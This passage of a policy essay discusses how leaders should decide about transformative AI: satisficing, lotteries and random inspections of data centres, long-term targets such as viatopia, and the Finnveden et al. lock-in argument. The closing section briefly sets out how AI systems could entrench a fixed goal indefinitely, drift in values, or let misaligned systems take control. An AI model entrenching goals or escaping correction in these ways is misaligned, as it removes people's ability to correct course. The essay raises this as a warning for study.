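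The essays give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one humanity would reach only if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they might go. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Futures above 0.5 count as "mostly great".

Most societies since farming began have accepted slavery, the subjection of women or something similarly terrible, and often even the victims did not see it as wrong. A rich and peaceful future society could make an equally serious mistake without noticing. It might allow people to own conscious digital minds, for instance, or let whoever arrives first take the resources of other star systems.

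Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One factor close to zero therefore makes the total close to zero, even if all the others are high. With five factors, the average value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best feasible value, taken here as the 99.99th percentile, is about 0.64. (The essay uses the 99.9th percentile, which is 0.48.) Only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that 0.64.

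### Testing the premises

The result depends on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, perhaps because a society that reasons well gets most things right, about 13% of futures would be mostly great.

Multiplying the factors matters even more, because if people averaged them instead, failing on one of five could reduce the total by at most a fifth. Multiplication is plausible for some pairs, since a huge population is worth little if everyone in it is miserable. It is less plausible that a happy and free society would lose almost all its value by not being diverse enough.

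In the model, a society that reached 0.8 on every factor would score 0.8⁵, or 0.33, just over half of the best feasible result. A satisficer who sets a separate minimum for each factor, as Simon proposed for goals that people can't put on one scale, can therefore protect much of the value. But these minimums can't protect a factor that nobody has thought of, and according to the essays, their own list of possible mistakes is probably far from complete.

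A second argument is that if value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views put an upper limit on value, and on some of these a wonderful society in one solar system could come close to the limit. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find serious problems with such views, and think that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

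The essays also acknowledge that the conclusion is hard to accept. It can imply that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt the premises. The essays respond that an outcome can be worth hoping for even if gambling other people's lives on it would be wrong.

One example, a comparison of a cautious plan with an ambitious one, shows how much depends on the moral view. "Common-sense utopia" here means a society of a hundred billion happy, free people.

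| | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best feasible future | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of the worst feasible future | 0% | 10% |
| Value with no limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Value with limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Value with a limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

The values in the last three rows follow from the essays' illustrative figures. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two, and the worst future is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third. A satisficer would choose the cautious plan, but on the first view this gives up more than nine-tenths of the available value. Averaging the three views doesn't settle the choice, because the result depends on how they are put on a common scale. In the essays, one method strongly favours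 the cautious plan, another makes the two plans almost equal, and a third favours the ambitious one.

A leader who isn't confident in the first view therefore has good reason to refuse the gamble. The argument is more persuasive as a warning against making a merely acceptable future permanent.

### Good enough for the next step

A leader can take the first good-enough option today without treating the result as humanity's permanent state. For any series of linked choices, Simon suggested scoring each option twice, once for its immediate results and once for the position it leaves people in for later choices. For AI, an option might pass on the first score if it keeps the risk of disaster over the coming year below a set limit, and on the second if a later government can still reverse the decision and no small group gains permanent control.

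Taking the first good-enough option is consistent with the essays' claim that the best outcomes are a narrow target, because their model describes futures in which nobody makes a serious effort to reach them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a working aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. If today's decision leaves later generations free and able to aim for the best outcomes, taking an acceptable step now may lose very little.

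A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* asked why anyone should aim for a great future that humanity will probably not reach, when steady improvement would reliably bring gains. Moorhouse answered that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for finding good actions, and doesn't oblige anyone to take whichever gamble gives the highest chance of one. He hopes both approaches will mostly lead to the same steps, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. He also pointed out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be vastly better than the world today.

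The two approaches will sometimes lead to different choices. The same reader mentioned the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who described cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the best outcome. For example, a government might make AI safer this year by giving one agency complete control over it, but this could make a free and varied future harder to reach.

Small losses can also accumulate. If each of 20 acceptable steps rules out 5% of the best value still within reach, only about 36% is left (0.95²⁰). Leaders who judge each step separately would never see a loss large enough to stop them. The required level of later freedom should therefore be measured from a fixed starting point, so that each new decision is counted together with the earlier ones. Some decisions, such as a lock-in, have no next step, so the standard for them has to be the final outcome itself. Leaders can also address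 accumulating losses by aiming for an intermediate state from which many good futures remain possible, an approach that belongs with long-term targets.

### How the level and the list go wrong

Simon observed that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't. This makes sense for someone selling a house, because low offers are evidence about the market. But when a leader's staff have drafted the options, weak ones may show only that the staff were tired or rushed. If they present three poor plans for containing a dangerous model, the least bad one starts to look acceptable, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

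The repair of Fable 5 shows why the standard for "good enough" should be set before the options are judged. The US government had acted without a formal threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier met a standard officials already had in mind or officials settled for what it could do.

This kind of drift is easier to notice if the group writes down the level and the reason for it before anyone presents a plan. The group can then lower the level if time runs short or outside evidence shows that nothing better exists, but not just because the first drafts were disappointing. Before the group lowers it, someone should try to invent another option. Simon found that people do this readily. He gave students and friends a business problem in which one choice could bring a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were reluctant to stay within the options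 he allowed and tried to think of safer ones.

Whoever orders the list can control the decision even if the level is right. If four of ten plans would pass, a satisficer takes whichever of the four comes first, so an official who knows the level can get any of them chosen by listing that plan before the other three. The earlier calculation, in which options accepted at a level of 0.8 averaged 0.90, assumed that the order was unrelated to quality. If an official puts a favourite that scores exactly 0.8 at the top, the leader accepts it and gets 0.8.

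The official need not intend any manipulation. Simon describes a study he did with Dearborn in which executives read about a company and identified its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly named sales, while manufacturing executives named internal organisation. A defence ministry and a trade ministry would probably also start their lists of responses to a Chinese AI breakthrough with different plans, and each might honestly think it had put the obvious options first.

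To reduce this influence, a leader can ask two departments for separate lists and have someone from outside both decide the order. Putting the most easily reversed plans first is a reasonable default, because if the first plan to pass is a mistake, the government can reverse it and examine the rest.

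## Choosing at random

A leader can shuffle a list of plans so that nobody gains influence by choosing the order. Leaders can also choose at random to settle a decision between options that are equally good or that nobody can compare, to find candidates when there are too many possibilities to search them all, or to protect themselves against a bad guess or a rival who tries to predict the choice.

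The philosopher Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip. The standard argument against doing so is that a lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of its options, so it can't be higher than that of the best option. Someone who can put a probability on every state of the world therefore never needs a lottery. Icard finds two situations where this argument fails. In the first, people have no time left to think and the best choice they can see involves chance. In the second, they can't remember everything they have observed.

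### Equal options and options nobody can compare

Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing the two in 1977. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent, as with two identical cans of soup. A minister who needs a laboratory to test a model has to pick if the two available are equally good.

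Any way of breaking a tie is acceptable in decision theory, but a draw has an advantage over a minister's whim. Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, calls this a sanitizing effect, because a draw uses no reasons and so can't be influenced by bad ones. If the minister's brother-in-law runs one of the laboratories, a draw stops that from influencing the choice. But it also excludes good reasons. According to a review of Stone's 2011 book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers lots proper when the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones. That condition is easy to meet when choosing between two equal laboratories, but much harder to meet when deciding whether to halt a dangerous model.

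People can also lack a preference between options because the options differ in ways that nobody can measure on one scale. Suppose advisers are comparing two plans for a powerful model. One leaves it with its developer under inspection, and the other moves it to a government laboratory, where it is less likely to be stolen but officials have more power over it. The advisers have no preference. Then the first plan becomes slightly cheaper. If they still have no preference, the plans were not exactly equal to begin with, because the saving would then have made the first plan better.

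The advisers might be unable to rank the plans only because they lack facts, though Chang (2017), who studies hard choices, calls this explanation "seemingly attractive". If no adviser can name a finding that would let them rank the plans, choosing at random gives up nothing that another intelligence report could have supplied.

However, repeated draws between such options can do harm. The government might start with the cheaper version of the first plan, then reopen the question and draw the second plan. If it reopened the question again after the cheaper contract had lapsed, it might draw the original first plan, which everybody agrees is worse than the cheaper version it started with. The result of a draw should therefore stand until there is new evidence.

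### Drawing from a list too long to read

A pause with ten features, each with five possible settings, has almost ten million versions (5¹⁰). Nobody can read them all, but a computer can draw some at random. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of versions, so the chance that n draws all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 59 draws.

| Options drawn | Chance of at least one from the best 10% | From the best 5% | From the best 1% |
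|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 29 | 95% | 77% | 25% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These chances are almost the same for ten thousand versions as for ten million. But having a good option among the 59 helps only if somebody can recognise it. Suppose a quick check passes every option from the best 5%, but also wrongly passes one in ten of the rest. About three of the 59 options belong to the best 5%, so the check passes those three and five or six of the other 56. A leader who takes any option that passes has only about a one-in-three chance of getting one from the best 5%. Checking all 59 options at a minute each would also take about an hour.

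The best 5% of ten million versions of a pause is still about half a million, and if nearly all pauses are bad, most of those will be bad too. A random draw also can't include a feature that nobody put on the list. Experienced advisers will usually propose better plans than a random generator, so random drawing works best as a supplement, to bring up combinations they would not have considered. Similarly, AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, randomises which moves it explores before it chooses one.

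Icard describes a common rule for learning by trial, which is to choose each option with a probability that matches how good it looks. A diner following this rule mostly orders a dish they like and sometimes tries another, which can help them choose better on later visits. On a last visit there are no later meals to benefit, and a leader facing a single decision is in the same position. If one plan has a 60% chance of being the better of two, choosing it is right 60% of the time, while drawing lots at 60 to 40 is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

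The argument from limited memory is more surprising, because it applies even to someone who reasons perfectly. Icard imagines an observer watching a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, who can remember only their current guess about which it is. Without randomizing, the observer does best by guessing 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses. After 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin will have landed tails by then. If the observer instead switches back to guessing 99% after about 3% of later heads, chosen at random, accuracy stays at about 77%, because the observer can recover from a mistake. This could matter for an automatic monitor that receives far more requests than it can store, but it matters less for a head of government, whose staff keep records.

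### Keeping a rival guessing

Choosing at random is most useful against an opponent trying to predict the decision. In Icard's example, a goalkeeper who works out that the kicker favours the right must worry that the kicker has foreseen this. No goalkeeper, however clever, can predict the choice of a kicker who picks a side at random.

Random inspections can make it harder to cheat on an agreement about AI centres. Suppose two governments agree to leave ten large centres idle, and inspectors can visit two a week. If the visits follow a known schedule, a government can cheat by training models between visits. If the inspectors draw two centres at random each week, a centre used in breach of the agreement for ten weeks has about an 89% chance of being visited in that time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

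The inspectors have to choose centres by a properly random draw. Elster's lectures *Taming Chance* (1987), later developed into the book *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), describe how people who try to be random tend to vary their choices instead. University examiners, for instance, seem to avoid repeating last year's topics, which students could exploit. Similarly, if inspectors never returned to a centre they had just visited, its owner would know when it was safe to cheat.

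If intelligence suggests that one centre is far more likely to cheat, inspectors should visit it more often instead of giving every centre an equal chance. Even against an opponent who randomises perfectly, drawing lots does no better than any fixed move that the lottery includes, so it is hard to say why a player must randomise. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that it is difficult to make sense of deciding at random without accepting some awkward consequences. Icard gives a more practical answer, which is that a kicker with no time to find a better strategy can at least guarantee even odds by choosing at random. Inspectors who doubt that they can outthink a government are in much the same position.

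### A lottery as a hedge against regret

In the earlier table of a halt, a one-month pause and continuing, minimax regret favoured the pause, whose largest regret was 20. A lottery appears to do better. Let q be the chance of drawing the halt, with the pause otherwise. The expected regrets are:

- **Severe danger:** 20(1 − q)
- **Moderate danger:** 15q
- **No danger:** 30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

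Raising q lowers the expected regret under severe danger and raises it under moderate danger and no danger. The highest of the three is minimized when 20(1 − q) = 10 + 20q, which gives q = 0.25. With a 25% chance of the halt and a 75% chance of the pause, the expected regret is 15 under severe danger, 3.75 under moderate danger and 15 under no danger. The highest expected regret is therefore 15, compared with 20 if the pause is certain. Adding a small chance of continuing would raise it.

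The draw selects the halt one time in four and the pause otherwise. After the draw, the leader faces a possible regret of 30 with the halt or 20 with the pause, and neither result leaves a possible regret of 15. The average of the two worst cases, weighted by their chances, is 22.5, which is higher than the possible regret of 20 from ordering the pause without a draw.

### Whether the gain is real

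The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made the classic argument for such a hedge in 1961. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version with two urns. The first contains 49 white and 51 red balls. The second contains 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A player bets on drawing white from the first urn, or green or yellow from the second, and wins if that colour is drawn. Many people choose white because they know the odds. Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on green for heads and yellow for tails. This gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the second urn contains, which is better than the 49% chance from betting on white.

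The objection is that the hedge works only for a player who can commit to the result of the toss. A player who gets heads now holds a bet on green with unknown odds, which is what the player wanted to avoid. The player will then want to toss again, and may end up betting on white.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested this by offering some participants a fourth bet, in which somebody else would toss the coin after the draw from the urns and place the bet for them. Without further explanation, 26% took it and 37% bet on white. After two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other pointing out that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed, 55% took the coin and 23% bet on white. Among participants who saw similar videos but could only imagine a coin, 58% bet on white. Each of these groups had only 54 to 60 people, but the difference between 58% and 23% is unlikely to be due to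 chance. Many people seem to value the hedge once somebody else guarantees to carry it out.

A supporter of the AI lottery can say that its guarantee is just as good. The lottery's expected regret is at most 15 whatever the true state of the world, and the leader can be sure of this without knowing how likely each state is. Expected regret still matters when the decision happens only once, just as a patient having one operation has good reason to prefer a 15% risk of death to a 20% risk.

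But the leader creates the lottery's risk on purpose, while the patient faces a risk that more thought can't remove. Any adviser who can state probabilities will find that either the halt or the pause does at least as well as the lottery. With the chances used earlier (5% severe, 15% moderate, 80% none), the lottery's expected value is about −17, compared with −12.75 for the pause. The guarantee also assumes that the state of the world doesn't respond to the draw. A rival who sees the result and then does the most harmful thing would bring back the average of 22.5.

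Whether the lottery helps also depends on why the leader wants to limit regret. If the aim is to avoid looking foolish in hindsight, it can't help, because people will see only that the country halted or paused, with the full regret of whichever it did. A leader who uses the rule only because nobody can supply probabilities has more reason to rely on the lower regret calculated for the lottery. Even then, if the draw selects a halt, the leader has to carry it out although the same rule, applied again a minute later, would reject it.

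The case against the lottery is stronger for a single irreversible choice. The reduction from 20 to 15 is a real property of the procedure, and it could justify a policy that a government will apply to many separate cases. But a leader who will live with one result can take little comfort from it.

Sometimes a government can get the lower figure without drawing lots. If there are four similar models, it can halt one and pause three. The average regret per model is then 15 under either severe danger or no danger, and this is the actual result instead of an average over possible draws. This works only if the harms from separate models add up. If any one of the paused models could cause the whole disaster, halting the fourth doesn't reduce the regret by a quarter.

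### Tossing a coin over a major life decision

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) studied people who let a coin influence important decisions. In January 2013 he opened a website where anyone struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Visitors made 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Heads generally meant making a change and tails meant keeping things as they were. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

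On the decisions that outside raters judged important, only about 56% of people followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Heads raised the share who made a change by about 11 percentage points.

Levitt's estimates imply that, six months after a coin toss about an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale than those who got tails. He assumes that the coin affected happiness only by causing changes. If so, the whole difference comes from the roughly 11% whose behaviour it altered, who gained an average of about 2.2 points (0.24 / 0.11), with a margin of error from roughly 0.9 to 3.4. After two months there was no clear gain.

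The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to toss a coin about a decision in their own lives. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months. He calculates that a quarter or more of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at that point may have come from participants who followed the coin being more likely to reply, though he found no sign that this distorted the result on happiness. The estimates for single questions are very rough. For example, the estimated gain in happiness from quitting a job is 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to believe.

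The experiment compares heads with tails, so it can't show whether people who toss a coin do better than people who keep thinking. If change made hesitant people happier, the two options were not equal, and the best advice would have been to make the change without tossing. Levitt reads the result as evidence that people are too cautious about major changes. His reading fits what Sheffer and colleagues found about politicians and the status quo, but it doesn't apply to releasing a dangerous model. Someone who regrets leaving a job can look for another one, and the people who tossed Levitt's coins mostly bore the risk themselves.

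### When a leader can defend a draw

Societies that use lots for serious matters usually screen the candidates first. Elster describes how Israel ranked applicants for public housing by need and then drew lots among those with similar scores. Some research funders, such as New Zealand's Health Research Council, have awarded certain grants by lot among proposals that reviewers had already judged good enough. A funder makes many modest awards, so a few unlucky draws matter little, and it can later compare the winning proposals with those that lost the draw. A government that makes a decision about transformative AI with a single draw has neither advantage.

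A powerful actor should choose at random only among options that have each passed a standard set in advance, including a limit on catastrophic risk. Giving an unacceptable option a 10% chance of being chosen doesn't make it acceptable. The actor should also choose at random only when the remaining options are equal as far as anyone can tell, or impossible to compare, and there is no time to learn more.

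Sharing out a burden is an easier case. Two governments might agree that inspectors should visit both countries but disagree about which country goes first. A coin toss gives each government an equal chance and doesn't require either to admit that the other deserves to win.

A random draw can go wrong. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials mixed the numbers so badly that none between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Rivals may also cheat. Elster retells the story of Darius, who agreed with his competitors that the Persian throne would go to the man whose horse neighed first, and then arranged for his horse to expect a mare at the meeting place. Elster suggests using a past event, which neither side can influence, and letting one side propose the event while the other decides which choice each result stands for. Two governments could do this with the last digit of an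 old public statistic that neither has looked up.

The method and the list of options should be public, or at least on record with a body that can hold the leader to account. For inspections, the government would publish the odds but keep next week's result secret. A record made before the draw also stops a leader from repeating the draw after an unwelcome result. According to Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, the economist John Harsanyi raised this difficulty that nobody has to follow the coin.

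Accountability is a serious objection even if the draw is honest. Elster quotes the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who imagined Congress investigating a commander who had chosen a ruinous plan by throwing dice. A commander who cared only about his career would avoid the dice, even where they were the best defence against a clever enemy. Prior approval can help with repeated choices, such as patrols, because the commander can point to the whole record, but it helps much less after a single disaster. A leader who decides to draw lots, and sets the options and their odds, remains responsible for all three decisions.

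People who lose a draw also deserve a reason to accept the result. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand do not provide this reason unless the loser could easily have won. A laboratory that loses a draw for a testing contract has that reason. Someone harmed by a released model may have had nothing to win, if the draw only decided whether to release the model now or slightly later.

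A leader may also choose at random too early. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held that for any random method there is a better one that isn't random but takes more thought. Suppose two plans look equal, but one is better by 20 units. A random choice picks the better plan half the time. If another hour of work would raise that chance to 70%, the hour is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, and the leader should take it unless the delay would do more than 4 units of harm. Because the stakes of transformative AI are high, even a small improvement in the odds can justify an hour of work.

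Further thought is only worthwhile, though, if it might change the answer. Elster suspects that people avoid lotteries mainly because they dislike admitting that they don't know: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." If advisers have compared two plans for three hours without finding a difference, while an attack is doing damage, a fourth hour may only make the eventual choice look better considered.

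## Committing early to a long-term target

Drawing lots settles one decision, but leaders who expect a long series of linked decisions about AI can save more effort by choosing a long-term target early and checking whether each later option leads to it. A target also helps separate organisations work together, and it can lead outsiders to plan around it. But leaders can choose the wrong target, and advanced AI may make a wrong one much harder to drop.

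### How a plan saves thought

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) begins with the problem that the world keeps changing while people and robots think. By the time an agent has weighed every available option, the facts it relied on may be out of date.

Their answer is to treat a plan as a commitment that limits later thinking. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon stops asking how best to spend the afternoon, works out only how to get there, and ignores anything that would make them miss it. In the design for an artificial agent, a filter first checks only whether each new option fits the existing plans. The agent then carefully weighs the options that pass. The filter saves time only if it is much quicker than the weighing.

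Suppose a government will make ten linked decisions about AI, on matters such as chips, testing and treaties, with ten options for each. The best chip policy may depend on the treaty, so officials have to compare whole plans. There are ten billion possible plans, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 19,000 years. If a target leaves only two options for each decision, there are 1,024 plans, which would take about 17 hours to review. Officials would also need a hundred quick checks, one for each option, to narrow the choices to two per decision.

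The filter can also discard the best plan. If it has a 5% chance of doing so at each step, the best plan survives all ten steps only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A government that could never have found the best plan among ten billion loses little when the filter discards it, unless that plan was the only one that avoided a disaster.

Bratman and colleagues recommend plans that set the goal and leave the means open for as long as possible. Someone can decide to buy a book today before choosing how to get to the shop or how to pay. Detailed plans for the distant future are mostly wasted effort, because circumstances change. But someone has to choose the means eventually, and a government that announces a target for 2035 and never decides how to reach it has not really adopted the target.

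An agent that never considered options incompatible with its plans would ignore emergencies. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option that the filter has rejected. In one example, a repair robot called Rosie arrives to replace the tube in a broken display and finds that somebody has turned the contrast off. Reconsidering is worthwhile because turning the contrast up costs far less than replacing the tube. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable, but Rosie spends so long comparing repair with replacement that the small saving isn't worth the time. A more sensitive override misses fewer real opportunities but causes more pointless reviews, and no setting avoids both kinds of mistake.

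### Kennedy's Moon goal

President Kennedy set the best-known target of this kind within six weeks. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether any space programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win".

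Johnson checked feasibility, cost and political support before recommending a Moon landing. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* reports that NASA's deputy administrator told him a landing was possible by 1967 at the earliest, for about $33 billion, and that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun saw "an excellent chance" of landing a crew before the Soviets did. Johnson also sounded out senators, business leaders and officials. On 25 May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade.

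The goal let people who never met coordinate their work. NASA says it designed the later part of its Mercury programme, and all of Gemini and Apollo, to achieve that goal. Gemini crews practised docking two spacecraft, for example, because Apollo crews would have to do it near the Moon. The speech did not specify how to land on the Moon, and NASA did not decide until 1962 to send a small lander down from lunar orbit.

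In the text published by NASA, Kennedy also asked for $531 million in the first year, estimated that the goal would need another seven to nine billion dollars over the next five years, and said it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. A leader who has named a date and a cost loses face by retreating, so contractors had more reason to hire engineers and build factories in advance. A government that wants rivals to believe it is committed to an AI target could likewise make an early purchase, such as equipment for inspecting its own data centres.

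Kennedy was less single-minded than this suggests, because he was also exploring a joint programme with the Soviet Union, as Garber shows in *Multiple Means to an End*. Eight days before the speech, he told his brother and his secretary of state to raise it with Soviet officials. He proposed a joint lunar mission to Khrushchev in June and repeated the idea at the United Nations in 1963. Garber thinks Kennedy seemed unsure of his decision and kept returning to it. Even so, Kennedy kept the goal of a landing while leaving open whether to compete or cooperate with the Soviets.

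Apollo is a limited model for AI because its target was unusually easy to assess. Engineers could judge whether a Moon landing was feasible, and everybody would know whether the astronauts had come home. Engineers can't judge whether a good society with superintelligence is feasible, and not everybody would know whether it had been achieved. Apollo is also famous because it succeeded, and people remember fewer of the national targets that governments announced and missed.

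### One goal, several methods

A project with a fixed goal can still pursue several methods. When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, its scientists could estimate the material needed for an atomic bomb only to within a factor of ten. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the project responded by working on several methods at once. James Conant, one of its scientific leaders, reasoned that five ways of separating uranium looked equally promising but that some might take six months or a year longer than others, so dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

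The project built plants for two of the separation methods and produced plutonium as a second bomb material. It also worked on two bomb designs. The simpler one fired one piece of material into another, like a gun. In the other, called implosion, explosives crushed a plutonium core from all sides.

By the summer of 1944 the project had a usable design for a uranium bomb, but neither uranium plant was enriching the material enough. Plutonium from the first large reactor split spontaneously about five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have fizzled, and the project had no other usable design for plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around implosion within two weeks. Groves added a third uranium method that the project had earlier rejected, and engineers fed the output of each plant into the next. Lenfle points out that the methods succeeded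 in combination, whereas earlier writers had described parallel work as a race in which managers pick a winner.

Trying more methods at once soon stops adding much. If each has an independent 40% chance of working, two give a 64% chance that at least one works, three give 78% and four give 87%, but a fifth adds only about five points. RAND economists concluded in the 1950s that the benefit falls quickly after three or four. Trying methods in parallel is most useful when time is short and early trials are cheap, and it is safe only if a failed trial does little damage. A government can fund four ways of detecting deception by AI systems, but it can't both publish and withhold a dangerous model to compare the results.

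### Rival targets for a world with superintelligence

The most ambitious target is a specified ideal society. Officials can easily screen options by comparing each one with a detailed blueprint. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill rejects this approach because people in every generation have felt sure what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found obvious mistakes in it. He expects the same of any utopia people design today.

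At the other extreme, leaders can do without a distant target and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar view protopianism. People can agree that a disease is bad without agreeing on an ideal society, and they can see fairly soon whether a cure works. MacAskill sees much merit in this approach, but he objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and leaders would need some way to rank them. For example, speeding up AI might cure diseases sooner, while slowing it down might leave time to improve security and cooperation. A leader who looks only at the most urgent problem may choose a quick gain that damages the long-term future.

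MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. The idea appeals to anyone who thinks present moral views contain serious mistakes. But someone would have to keep the world stable during the debate, and anyone powerful enough to stop every dangerous project might also be powerful enough to decide the debate's outcome.

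MacAskill's newer proposal is viatopia, a society that has not settled on its final form but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that would look like. The long reflection is one possible version. He compares people in our position to lost travellers, who can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go. He lists ten useful conditions. Five are things a society would want whatever its aims, such as scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The other five help a society steer, and include keeping many futures possible and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time.

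Readers of Forethought's newsletter have raised several objections. One thinks that if people could discuss productively where they want to go, they would already have done so, and that hoping for consensus is therefore itself utopian. Viatopia requires less agreement than a final destination would, but governments would still have to agree on who holds power in the meantime. Other readers worry that time is short and that the public won't want to slow down. Another asks whether a safe superintelligence would answer these questions better than humans. It might, but people would first have to make it safe and decide how far to rely on its answers.

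A more immediate problem for a leader in a hurry is that the target is vague. MacAskill calls his list provisional and says that a "sufficiently-specified" version should guide the transition, so the list still has to be made specific. Two decisions show how much this matters.

| Target | A company offers AI that would prevent pandemics, in return for a contract no later government can cancel | A government must choose between slowing AI for six months and continuing |
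|---|---|---|
| Ideal society | Depends on the blueprint | Depends on the blueprint |
| Urgent problems first | Probably accept | Depends which problem seems most urgent |
| Long reflection | Refuse the permanent contract | Probably slow down, if the pause makes catastrophe less likely |
| Viatopia | Refuse the permanent contract | Unclear |

The first question is easy to answer using viatopia, because a permanent contract closes off futures. The second is harder because items on the list conflict. Slowing down may reduce the risk of catastrophe but delay material abundance and scientific knowledge, and the items have no weights. If officials can use the list to discard only two of ten options at each of the ten linked decisions, 8¹⁰ plans remain, or about 1.1 billion. The concept is therefore more useful at present for rejecting permanent mistakes than for choosing among reversible policies.

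### Why a wrong target could last

In the past, people eventually escaped most bad targets. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion returned after his death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove much of what used to end such regimes, including leaders' deaths, foreign invasion and rebellion.

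They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument then has three steps:

1. **Preserving the goal.** Institutions could store detailed values in digital minds, keep copies in many places and use error correction to prevent any change.
2. **Pursuing the goal.** AI systems could do all the work that now depends on people, who have aims of their own and may disobey.
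3. **Defending the goal.** If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could watch potential rivals cheaply and survive for at least millions of years.

The second step is the weakest, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody yet knows how to give AI systems exactly the intended goals, and a system that keeps learning might gradually change its values. An institution could respond by restoring an original copy for important decisions, or by letting several copies vote. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of drifting, the chance that at least two drift is about 0.03%. But voting won't help if the copies all learn the same misleading lesson. A sufficiently conservative institution could keep its systems away from unsettling ideas altogether, but this would halt progress in philosophy and perhaps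 in technology.

Even if developers never learn to give AI the right goals, the old flexibility might not return, because misaligned systems could take control. Another objection is that careful moral thinking might lead every society towards similar values. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could hold on to a wrong target, and Finnveden and colleagues accept this limit. Death may also matter less than their account suggests. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

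They argue mainly that such stability is feasible and say little about how likely it is. The third step needs something close to a world government, which seems unlikely while the United States and China compete. But a government could get there in stages, by first securing its rule for a few decades and then using that time to extend it. Any fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state also adds up, so 0.1% a year becomes 63% over a thousand years.

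Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. Leaders can doubt this and still take the warning seriously, since AI systems that enforced a mistaken target for even fifty years could do enormous harm. Some stability is still desirable, for instance to protect basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as elections or moral reflection.

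### Why leaders stay with a failing target

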